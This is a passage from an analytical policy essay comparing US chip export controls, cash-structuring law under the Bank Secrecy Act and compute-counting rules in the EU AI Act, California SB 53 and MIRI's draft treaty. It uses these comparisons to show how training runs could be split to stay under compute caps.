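Before the halt, Nvidia was still designing chips for the Chinese market. Liu reported in August, in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, that the company planned small shipments of another tailored chip by the end of the year. It is unclear whether Nvidia still plans to ship it.

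By this point, the processing figures were a poor guide to what Nvidia could sell. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describes the H200 arrangement as a special licensing agreement negotiated by the US and China. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had already warned in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the US was sending mixed signals about the aims of its policy. The government was reopening chip sales to China while Congress considered its bill on remote access.

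### Adding up rented chips

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips that they could not buy, because data centres in countries such as Singapore could get those chips without a licence. The Biden administration had written a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the requirement and did not formally replace it until November 2026.

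The replacement, in force since 19 November, is closer to an aggregation rule for compute. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The count includes "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

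At the speed MIRI assumes, 750 H100s would reach its cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days. The US threshold therefore allows a lot of training that MIRI would ban. A customer could also rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several data centres. Whether BIS would add these rentals together depends on whether the centres count as linked. A customer has a better argument that they don't if it runs a separate stage of training in each.

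Smuggling is a different problem from designing chips to fall under the limits. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed may have sent about $12 billion worth of chips to China between March 2024 and June 2025. Nvidia now says it will require certain foreign cloud providers to let it verify where their chips are. Such checks can expose illegal shipments, but the A800 would have passed them because Nvidia had no need to hide where it sold the chip.

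### The 50% affiliates rule

Export controls also restrict buyers by name. The Entity List identifies foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods, but for years its restrictions did not automatically cover their legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties hold at least 50%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the agency adds holdings together, so the rule covers a company owned 30% by one listed party and 20% by another. The agency also applies the rule through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule covers the third, even though the listed company's economic share of it is only a quarter.

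Companies can still structure ownership to avoid the rule. Because it depends on ownership rather than control, a listed company could hold 49% of a buyer and appoint most of its board without automatically bringing the buyer under the rule. An exporter that knows a listed party has a stake but can't establish its size must investigate, obtain a licence or find an applicable exception. This requirement discourages unclear ownership, but a clearly documented 49% stake doesn't trigger it.

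The US government suspended the rule after six weeks. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) says it agreed to do so in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The suspension began on 10 November 2025. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS wrote the return date into the regulation, so the rule would come back on 10 November 2026 unless the agency acted.

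In September 2026, Bessent announced that the trade truce would continue until 10 January 2027, but BIS did not immediately extend its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) described companies as "left to assume" that an extension would follow. BIS published the extension on 9 November, the day before the rule was due to return. The rule is now due back on 10 January, though another extension is possible.

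Meanwhile, companies have had to prepare for a rule that may never apply for long. They need to research their customers' owners, revise contracts and decide whether to accept orders for delivery after January. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS made no substantive changes and did not consider public comments on the original rule before extending the suspension. The rule was delayed because Beijing wanted it removed and had rare earths to offer in return, not because of the 50% test itself.

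### The case for compliant chips

Nvidia defended the A800 by saying it met the government's "clear test". This defense has considerable merit. A published limit defines what a company may sell as well as what it may not, and if officials object to every product just below the limit, the real limit is lower and the company doesn't know what it is. Nvidia also didn't disguise the A800's specifications or ship it under a false name.

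Exporters also value clear tests because even a small supplier with no interest in approaching the limit needs to know which goods require a licence. The 2022 rule included a catch-all for goods elsewhere on the control list that matched the restricted chips' performance. Companies told BIS that this was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, and in 2023 the agency replaced it with nine named categories.

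A compliant chip defeats the purpose of the rule if its designer gave up little useful performance. If BIS had been right that slow links made chips much less useful for training, the policy would have succeeded with the A800, because Chinese buyers would have received a substantially worse product. BIS later found that such chips were nearly comparable to the restricted ones, which suggests that it had chosen the wrong measure.

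The H20 is easier to defend, because Nvidia gave up most of the processing power that BIS had said it cared about. But running a trained model also depends heavily on how quickly the chip can read from memory, which the 2023 limits did not cover. Officials could reasonably have concluded that the H20 was still too useful. If so, publishing a limit on memory speed would have made the change clear to every manufacturer, whereas a letter about one company's chip left the others to work it out.

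## How financial law treats payments split to avoid reporting

Nvidia broke no law when it designed the A800 to stay below a published limit, but a bank customer in the United States who splits a cash deposit to stay below a reporting threshold can go to prison. American banks, courts and tax investigators have worked with that threshold for about fifty years, so there is a long record of how people split deposits to avoid it and what happens when a government punishes them for doing so.

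### Adding up one day's cash

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank that takes in or pays out more than $10,000 in cash must file a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The threshold only triggers a report, and anyone may deposit as much cash as they like. A customer who avoids the report keeps information from investigators but doesn't get anything the law forbids.

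eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a federal regulation, also requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must total cash in and cash out separately. All its domestic branches count as one institution, and deposits made at night or over a weekend count as received on the next business day.

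Suppose a shopkeeper has $28,500 in cash and deposits it in three parts of $9,500.

| How the shopkeeper makes the deposits | Amount compared with $10,000 | Currency report |
|---|---|---|
| All on Monday, at one branch | $28,500 | Yes |
| All on Monday, at three branches of one bank | $28,500, if the bank knows they are for one person | Yes, if it knows |
| All on Monday, one in person and two through employees | $28,500, if the bank knows they are for one person | Yes, if it knows |
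| In the night safe on Saturday and Sunday, then at the counter on Monday | $28,500, because all three count as Monday's | Yes |
| On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | $9,500 each day | No |
| All on Monday, at three different banks | $9,500 at each bank | No |

The last two rows show large gaps. A customer who deposits $9,500 every business day puts about $2.4 million a year into the bank without triggering a currency report.

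The reporting rule is based on what a financial institution knows as a whole, even when each of its agents knows only part of it. FinCEN once ruled on a money-transfer company whose customer gave cash to two of its agents on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both.

Guidance from FinCEN (2012) lets banks presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, even if one individual owns them all. But the bank has to look at how the businesses run, because the presumption fails if they don't operate independently, for example if they share staff and premises or if one regularly pays another's bills.

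Ordinary businesses that receive cash follow a different rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) requires them to report more than $10,000 received in one transaction or in "2 or more related transactions". Payments from one buyer within 24 hours automatically count as related. Payments further apart count if the business knows, or has reason to know, that they belong to a connected series. A car dealer who takes $9,500 on each of three days for a $28,500 car therefore has to report the sale, while a bank that takes the same deposits doesn't. The dealer can apply the wider test because it knows what the money is for, which a bank usually doesn't.

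### The crime of structuring

In 1986 Congress made structuring itself a crime. Section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code forbids splitting transactions, at one bank or several, to evade the reporting requirement. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The government can also seize the money.

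TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the inspector general who audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), explains that deposits on different days are never added together for a currency report but can still constitute the offence of structuring. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday may have committed a crime even though the bank did not have to file a currency report.

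Whether it was a crime depends on why the shopkeeper did it. Someone whose insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises has a good reason to go to the bank before the till holds that much. That person's bank records would look the same as those of someone hiding drug money.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal, because the statute then punished only people who broke it "willfully". Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the staff told him they would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them, but the Court held that this wasn't enough. The majority thought that people might split up cash for innocent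 reasons and might not realise that doing so was a crime.

Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence the same year. According to TIGTA, the government now has to prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. It needn't prove that the person knew structuring was illegal, or that the money came from a crime.

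That made the offence much easier to prove. It also covered people who had done nothing wrong except avoid a reporting form, and investigators soon found that they were the easiest to catch.

### Suspicious activity reports

Banks file a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report, to alert investigators to patterns of deposits. It has a lower threshold and depends on judgment. Banks must report a transaction above $5,000, and businesses such as money transmitters one above $2,000, if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves illegal activity, which includes structuring. The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed.

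The shopkeeper's three deposits on three days could lead to such a report, since each is above $5,000 and together they look like an attempt to stay below $10,000. Banks have good reason to report nearly anything that looks odd, because they can be penalized for failing to file and an unnecessary report takes only some staff time.

Regulators have tried to correct this. In 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators jointly issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. As the law firm Orrick summarises it in *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank needn't file a suspicious activity report on a transaction or series of transactions at or near $10,000 unless it has some further reason to suspect unlawful activity. FinCEN said it wanted to stop institutions from spending resources on reports that don't help law enforcement.

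The guidance is sensible, because many shops take in around $9,500 on an ordinary day. It also treats closeness to a threshold as weak evidence of evasion, even for a bank that can see the customer's whole history.

### Seizures of legal money

The IRS's criminal investigators enforced the structuring law largely by seizing bank accounts. In October 2014 the New York Times reported that they were taking money without charging anyone, and that many owners gave up trying to get it back. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration then drew a random sample of civil seizures made mainly for structuring in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. It reviewed 301 investigations and could establish the source or purpose of the money in 278. In 252 of those, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source or that there was any illegal activity other than the structuring.

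Investigators had established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 each. Most of the owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

This is partly because investigators generally seized the money before interviewing its owner. They could do so because a pattern of deposits below $10,000 was enough to show probable cause, which is all a seizure warrant requires. They often interviewed the owner on the same day, before the owner knew the money was gone, and used the answers to establish knowledge and intent. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic defence or explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no sign that anyone had considered it. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a deal over the money.

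Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money, settled and moved on. Only one of the 252 owners took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had filed its complaint too late.

Agencies also stood to gain money from seizures. By September 2015, the government had kept $57.5 million from structuring seizures and had agreed to share $25.3 million of it with other agencies, nearly all of them state and local. TIGTA doesn't claim that this influenced which cases were chosen, but it gave investigators no reason to be more cautious.

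The sample shows that an enforcement programme meant to disrupt criminal enterprises spent most of its effort on people it couldn't connect to any other crime. The 91% figure does not mean that nine in ten people who structure are harmless, however. The sample covers only civil seizures based mainly on structuring, so it probably leaves out many cases in which investigators found a drug or fraud offence and charged that instead. The low number of tax violations is also a poor measure of how many owners were cheating on their taxes, because investigators seldom passed these cases on for an audit, and TIGTA thought that many of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance.

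In October 2014, the month the article appeared, the IRS adopted a policy of no longer seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with civil seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. The IRS also wrote to about 1,860 owners inviting them to ask for their money back.

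IRS investigators never accepted that they had broken the law. In Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, their chief, Richard Weber, points out that the Bank Secrecy Act doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal sources. He was right, so only agency policy restricted seizures of legally earned money, and a later chief could reverse it. In April 2017, members of both parties reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to write the restriction into law (Money Laundering News, 2017).

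In the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, Congress limited the IRS's power to seize money for structuring. The IRS may now seize it only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. Owners are also entitled to prompt notice and a court hearing. Structuring legal money is still a crime, even when the IRS cannot seize the money.

Convictions for structuring now appear to be rare. TRAC, a research group that collects federal enforcement records, listed four in fiscal year 2026 as of July in *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The count may leave out cases in which structuring was a secondary charge.

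### A threshold that inflation has tightened

Regulators have kept the $10,000 reporting threshold since the 1970s. The original amount would be roughly $80,000 today, so inflation has brought more ordinary payments under the rule. In a comment letter to regulators, Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says nobody has published data showing that $10,000 is the best threshold for catching criminals.

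A fixed compute cap, by contrast, gets looser over time because algorithms improve. When lawmakers fail to update the cash threshold, banks file too many reports, which is a nuisance, but a compute cap left unchanged for even a decade would no longer restrict much that matters. The American record suggests that legislatures seldom update such numbers.

Congress and the Treasury are discussing raising the reporting threshold. The Senate Banking Committee's *STREAMLINE Act*, an October 2025 bill, would raise it to $30,000. The bill would also raise the thresholds for suspicious activity reports and require the Treasury to adjust all the thresholds for inflation every five years (Office of Senator Kennedy, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025). FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July 2026 that officials might raise the thresholds but had not included this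 in their pending proposal (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Bessent said the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that would also depend on how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

The pending proposal, from April 2026, concerns how strictly regulators supervise banks. Once a bank had properly set up its programme against money laundering, regulators would act only on "significant or systemic failures" (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN, banking agencies propose to overhaul Bank Secrecy Act compliance*, 2026). FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every suspect transaction (National Law Review, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*). If the rule takes effect, banks should have less reason to file reports just to protect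 themselves.

In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower the recordkeeping threshold for transfers across US borders from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026)). Institutions must record and pass on identifying information for transfers above the threshold. *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (Keely, 2026) calls the plan controversial.

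Along the Mexican border, though, an order FinCEN renewed in September 2026 requires money-service businesses in certain parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000 as well. Moving $28,500 without a report takes thirty payments of $950 there, compared with three payments of $9,500 elsewhere. Customers can still split payments to stay under $1,000, and National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* notes that FinCEN encourages businesses to report those who seem to be doing so. The order lasts only until March 2027 and covers only named postal areas, so a customer may also be able to avoid it by driving to an area it doesn't cover.

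### What a compute treaty could borrow

A compute treaty that adds up a developer's work over time must set a period for the count, and the bank rule shows the risk of choosing a short one. If a treaty limited each developer to 10^24 FLOP a day, a developer with 11,000 H100s running at the speed MIRI assumes could train around the clock without reaching the limit. After a year, it would have used about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any threshold now in law.

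A limit of 10^24 FLOP in any twelve months would be far stricter. The example model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would need seven stages, and the last could begin only about six years after the first. By then, at the threefold yearly rate of progress, anyone could match the model with about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The twelve months would have to be a rolling period, because with calendar years a developer could run one stage in late December and another in early January, much as a bank customer can deposit $9,500 on Monday afternoon and again on Tuesday morning.

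Treaty drafters don't need a time window for adding up the computing used to train a single model, because a run that starts from saved weights is connected to the run that produced them, whether the gap is an hour or three years. The car dealer's rule about related payments therefore suits training better than the bank's rule about one day. Inspectors need a time window mainly when they, like cloud providers, add up a customer's computing without knowing which model it was used for.

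A treaty could use the phrase "by or on behalf of any person" almost unchanged. It would cover a contractor's run but not an independent company's work on published weights. FinCEN's approach to common owners is also useful, because an inspector can check for shared staff, premises and bills, and a company can't avoid the rule by selling its stake down to 49%.

However, treaty drafters should probably reverse FinCEN's presumption. Banks presume that commonly owned businesses are separate because most of them are, and if a bank is wrong, the government misses only one report. If a mistake could let someone train a banned model, it would be safer to count affiliates' computing together unless they show that they work independently.

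An AI treaty should also drop the condition that one institution must know of all the payments. If a customer splits a payment into $9,500 deposits at three banks, no bank adds them together, because none knows about the others. A treaty body that received every party's records could link the split pieces itself.

MIRI's approval band above 10^22 FLOP resembles the border order that required reports below $10,000. It forces a developer to cut a run into many more pieces, but the threshold is published, so the developer can still try to stay under it. Suspicious activity reports are harder to plan around, because a customer can't calculate what will make a bank employee suspicious. The 2025 guidance suggests how to write a similar duty for cloud providers. A provider would not have to treat a training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP as suspicious in itself, but would have to report a second run of the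 same size that loaded the first one's weights.

### Where the comparison fails

The structuring offence works because somebody with power over the depositor enforces it. A federal prosecutor can demand the bank's records, question the shopkeeper and take the case to a court that neither side controls. The bank that files the report is a separate company with its own legal duties. A treaty has no such prosecutor, and in MIRI's draft the United States and China sit on the council that would judge them. A state's own laboratory may also have no outside supplier that could report it. The knowledge requirement in *Ratzlaf* would be easy to meet, since a government can hardly claim not to know about a treaty it signed. But proving why a government arranged its computing work as it did would be much harder than proving why a man bought several cheques in one afternoon.

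Banks also have far more experience. American institutions file about 20 million currency reports and more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, and a bank can compare one restaurant's deposits with those of thousands of others. Scher and colleagues estimated that only 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. With so few models, and with training methods changing every year, nobody can say with much confidence what a normal sequence of runs looks like. However, the small number means inspectors could examine each case properly, whereas the IRS had to choose among a great many cases and often chose the easy ones.

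Money also adds up exactly. Three deposits of $9,500 equal one of $28,500, so a bank can apply the rule without asking what the customer gained by splitting the money. Compute adds up this neatly only across successive stages of one model, not when a developer merges or enlarges models. Regulators writing an aggregation rule for compute must decide how to count those cases, a choice bank regulators have not faced.

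The seizure record needs similar care, because it comes from a reporting trigger rather than a cap. The shopkeepers who structured legal money avoided a form but gained nothing they weren't allowed to have. A developer who splits a 6 × 10^24 FLOP run to stay under a cap of 10^24 ends up with the banned model, so fewer cases of splitting to avoid a cap should be harmless. But a university group that divides a project to stay below one of the treaty's lower thresholds, 10^22 FLOP, because it doesn't want to wait for inspectors' approval, is in much the same position as the shopkeepers. Punishing that group automatically, based on the pattern of its runs and before asking for an explanation, would repeat what the IRS did before 2014.

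## Counting rules in AI laws and treaty proposals

Bank regulators tell banks which deposits to add together and over what period. A compute limit needs similar rules for counting computing work, and the EU's are by far the most detailed. California's lawmakers covered the main point in one sentence, and MIRI's draft only partly settles it.

### What the EU counts

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, this total includes the computation behind anything a developer does to make the model more capable before releasing it. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data.

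In July 2025, the European Commission explained how it interprets these words in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, the provider (the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

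A provider therefore gains nothing by dividing its own training into stages. The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as work on the same model, even after release. If one company ordered all five runs described earlier, at 8 × 10^23 FLOP each, it would have to report 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

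An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), left unclear whether the count restarted when a company trained its own model further, because using enough compute could make the result a "distinct model". In the final version, only other companies' modifications can create a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

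The Commission also counts compute that changes no parameters. A developer that uses a model to write 100 samples of training text and keeps the best ten must count the operations for all 100, unless the data are public. If the developer merges several models or starts from existing weights, it must add the compute that trained them. This is stricter than Erben and colleagues' advice on mixtures of experts, which was to count only the largest component.

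Providers can leave failed experiments, safety testing and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, out of the count. They can also leave out the training of a teacher model used in distillation. In the earlier example of a student with 10 billion parameters, the possible totals were 6 × 10^23, 2.6 × 10^24 and 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU figure is 2.6 × 10^24, which includes running the teacher but not training it.

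The compute count would apparently drop to the lowest figure if the developer published the teacher's outputs before training on them, because public synthetic data don't count. The Commission's reason is that nobody may be able to tell such data from other public text. That makes sense for text a developer finds on the internet, but not for text it generated itself. Publishing the data gives them to competitors, so few companies would do it to avoid paperwork, but more might do it to stay under a cap.

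The Commission made two technical choices that matter for a treaty. It counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so a developer can't lower its count by calculating with fewer bits. It also accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^24, which is above MIRI's cap. A treaty with automatic consequences could instead compare the top of the range with the cap. A developer with a 30% margin would then have to stop at an estimate of about 7.7 × 10^23, which would give it a good reason to measure more precisely.

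### California, New York and MIRI

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a gap for fine-tuning. As Pistillo and Villalobos read it, the bill counted fine-tuning only if the original model had already passed 10^26 FLOP and the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could apparently have fine-tuned a model trained with 10^25 FLOP as much as it liked without the fine-tuning being counted.

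SB 53, which California passed a year later, closes this gap. Its 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, with no exemption for small amounts.

But SB 53 puts its duties on a "frontier developer", and as the law is worded, that developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations. If four companies in turn each used 4 × 10^25 operations to train the same model, the total would be 1.6 × 10^26, but none of the four would seem to have any of these duties. The law combines affiliates' revenue to decide whether a developer exceeds $500 million, above which it has further duties, but it doesn't add up their compute.

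*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists New York's RAISE Act among the bills that tie duties to cost or compute. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This cost floor exempts small models distilled cheaply from large ones, which a rule covering every model distilled from a frontier model would not. Legislators have since amended the act, so the clause is useful as a drafting idea but may not reflect current New York law.

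Scher and colleagues describe the aim of MIRI's draft as restricting the scale of training, "operationalized as total training FLOP", which suggests a running total. But the limits refer to "runs", which the draft does not define.

| Compute from | EU AI Act and guidelines | California SB 53 | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier runs on the same model | Counts if done by or for the provider | Counts | Unclear, because the cap applies to a run |
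| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Separate limit of 10^23 |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Probably doesn't count, because the limits cover training |
| Distillation | Running the teacher counts if its outputs stay private; training it doesn't | Not mentioned | Probably only the student's own training counts |
| Inherited open weights | Ignored for a modification of up to a third of the original compute | Part of the model's total, but apparently not of the developer's own | Doesn't count toward the post-training limit |
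| Affiliates | Counts if they act on the provider's behalf | Combined for revenue, not compute | The limits apply whoever does the training |

### The EU's one-third test

The Commission applies a provider's duties to a company that modifies another company's model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original as an indication of such a change.

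A third of the training compute of gpt-oss-120B is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that uses less than this to fine-tune the model usually has none of a provider's duties. A company that uses more must document its modification, have a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the company must also notify the Commission and carry out the safety work required for such models.

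The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number would cover a light modification of a huge model but miss a thorough retraining of a small one.

When the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. If gpt-oss-120B fell in the second group, this would lower the threshold for modifying it from 1.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 50. Modifiers of such models therefore have a strong incentive to produce an estimate, preferably a high one.

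The April 2025 draft had a second test, which the Commission dropped. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a modifier would also have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its compute and the original compute together passed 10^25 FLOP. For example, if a company added 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to another company's model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total would be 1.15 × 10^25, enough to meet the draft test. The July test doesn't cover this modification because the added compute is only 28% of the original.

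Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, had praised the dropped test because it stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among several firms. Dropping the test matters little for a single modification, because only models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP can pass the threshold with an addition of a third or less. With several modifications in a row, the starting model can be much smaller.

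Whether several modifications count together depends on who makes them. The original provider's modifications do, because they are part of the same model's life cycle. The guidelines contain no rule for anyone else's modifications, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third test without mentioning the question. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out the omission but advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act elsewhere refers to cumulative compute and to a model's whole life cycle.

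That is good advice, because the one-third figure is only an indication. The Commission judges each case, and it could easily treat a company that split a 40% modification into two of 20% as a provider. A treaty with automatic limits would have no one to make that judgment, so it would need to include the missing rule for adding modifications together.

### The 15% rule

The 15% rule that Pistillo and Villalobos propose does add successive rounds together. It counts fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate".

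To distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from retraining under another name, they set the threshold at the extra compute that lowers loss by 2%, the smallest fall they treat as a real gain. They calculated this as 14.4% more compute, assuming that loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is compute. This scaling law comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues.

The calculation is correct, but the scaling law doesn't quite fit this use. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, more compute can only reduce the part of the loss above a fixed floor of about 1.69. The formula predicts a total loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, so more compute can remove at most 0.25. Cutting the total by 2% means removing about 0.04 of that 0.25, which takes roughly three times the compute at the same exponent, not 15% more.

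By their own standard, the allowance could be far larger. An allowance of 15% may still be reasonable, since a drafter may want a small one, and fine-tuning aimed at particular skills can achieve a lot without changing the general loss much. But drafters should present it as a policy choice, not as the point at which improvement becomes measurable.

Their worked example also contains a slip. They write that with a 15% rule, models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would come within the American threshold of 10^26, but adding 15% to such a model gives only about 1.7 × 10^25. A model would have to start from about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^26 with a 15% addition. They may have been thinking of the fine-tuning itself, because 15% of 10^26 is 1.5 × 10^25.

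The mistake only slightly weakens their argument that regulators could cope, because they counted fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and even fewer would have been above 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Their other reassurance depends on the threshold being high. Fine-tuning with 15% of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $15 million, which only large organisations could afford. Using 15% of MIRI's cap would cost about $150,000, so the rule would also apply to university groups and small companies.

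### How repeated rounds get past a percentage

A percentage exemption can itself be structured. Suppose a rule ignores any modification below a third of the compute behind the model it modifies, and each round is compared with the model that the previous round produced. One round multiplies the total compute by up to 4/3. The next round's allowance is a third of that larger total, so the allowance grows along with the model. After n rounds the total is

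C_n = C_0 × (4/3)^n,

where C_0 is the original compute. Eight rounds multiply it by 9.99. With a 15% allowance the factor is 1.15 per round, and 17 rounds multiply the total by 10.8.

How fast the total can grow depends largely on which model the rule treats as the original. If the rule compares each round separately with the first model, the allowance stays the same size and the total can grow by the same amount each round. If it adds the rounds together before comparing, the total stops growing once they use up the allowance.

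| How the rule compares rounds | Rounds to reach ten times the compute, at one third | At 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Each with the model just before it | About 8 | 17 |
| Each with the first model, separately | About 27 | About 60 |
| All rounds together with the first model | Impossible; the total stops at 1.33 times | Impossible; the total stops at 1.15 times |

The EU guidelines don't specify which model counts as "the original model" after a second or third modification. On the most lenient reading, a model that starts just under 10^24 FLOP could reach nearly 10^25 in eight steps without any modifier exceeding the one-third threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos's wording about the aggregate suggests that the last row of the table applies, provided every later developer must use the first model as its baseline.

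A European company has little reason to go through eight rounds to avoid documentation duties. But under a cap, the same steps would produce a banned model, and as the earlier example of five runs showed, pausing between rounds barely reduces capability. The rounds also grow quickly. For a model that starts at 10^24 FLOP, the fifth round alone takes slightly more than 10^24 and the eighth about 2.5 × 10^24. A treaty that exempted modifications by percentage would therefore also need an absolute ceiling. Otherwise, it would allow single runs larger than the cap.

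### Adding the rounds together

To prevent this, all training after the original run counts toward one allowance, set at a fixed share of the original compute, and the total carries over when the model changes hands. If it didn't carry over, eight companies could do one round of training each, all starting from zero.

Drafters also have to define which rounds of training to add together. If 20 companies each fine-tune their own copy of gpt-oss-120B with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, adding up all 20 rounds would give 10^24 FLOP and penalize each company for the others' work. A model's total should instead include the training of every earlier version it was built from, but not that of other models built from the same original. If a developer merges two of the copies, the total should include the fine-tuning of both and count the original's training once.

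A rule like this requires developers to pass on a record with the model. For each round, the record would need to identify the starting and final weights and state how much compute was used, who ordered the work and the running total of compute. An inspector could check that one round started from the weights another produced by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the weights that change if any weight does. Without the record, the last developer in the chain may not know how much of the allowance is left.

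Chip logs can supply the compute figure. The Commission's formula is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's rated speed and U the share of that speed it achieves. A thousand H100s running for a day at half their rated speed perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so the log has to include the number format too.

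Accuracy matters more here than for a single run, because the Commission's 30% margin is twice the size of a 15% allowance. A 30% error in the original figure would change the allowance by 30%, which is tolerable. But calculating the additions by subtracting one estimated total from another could produce an error as large as the additions themselves, so developers should log each round separately.

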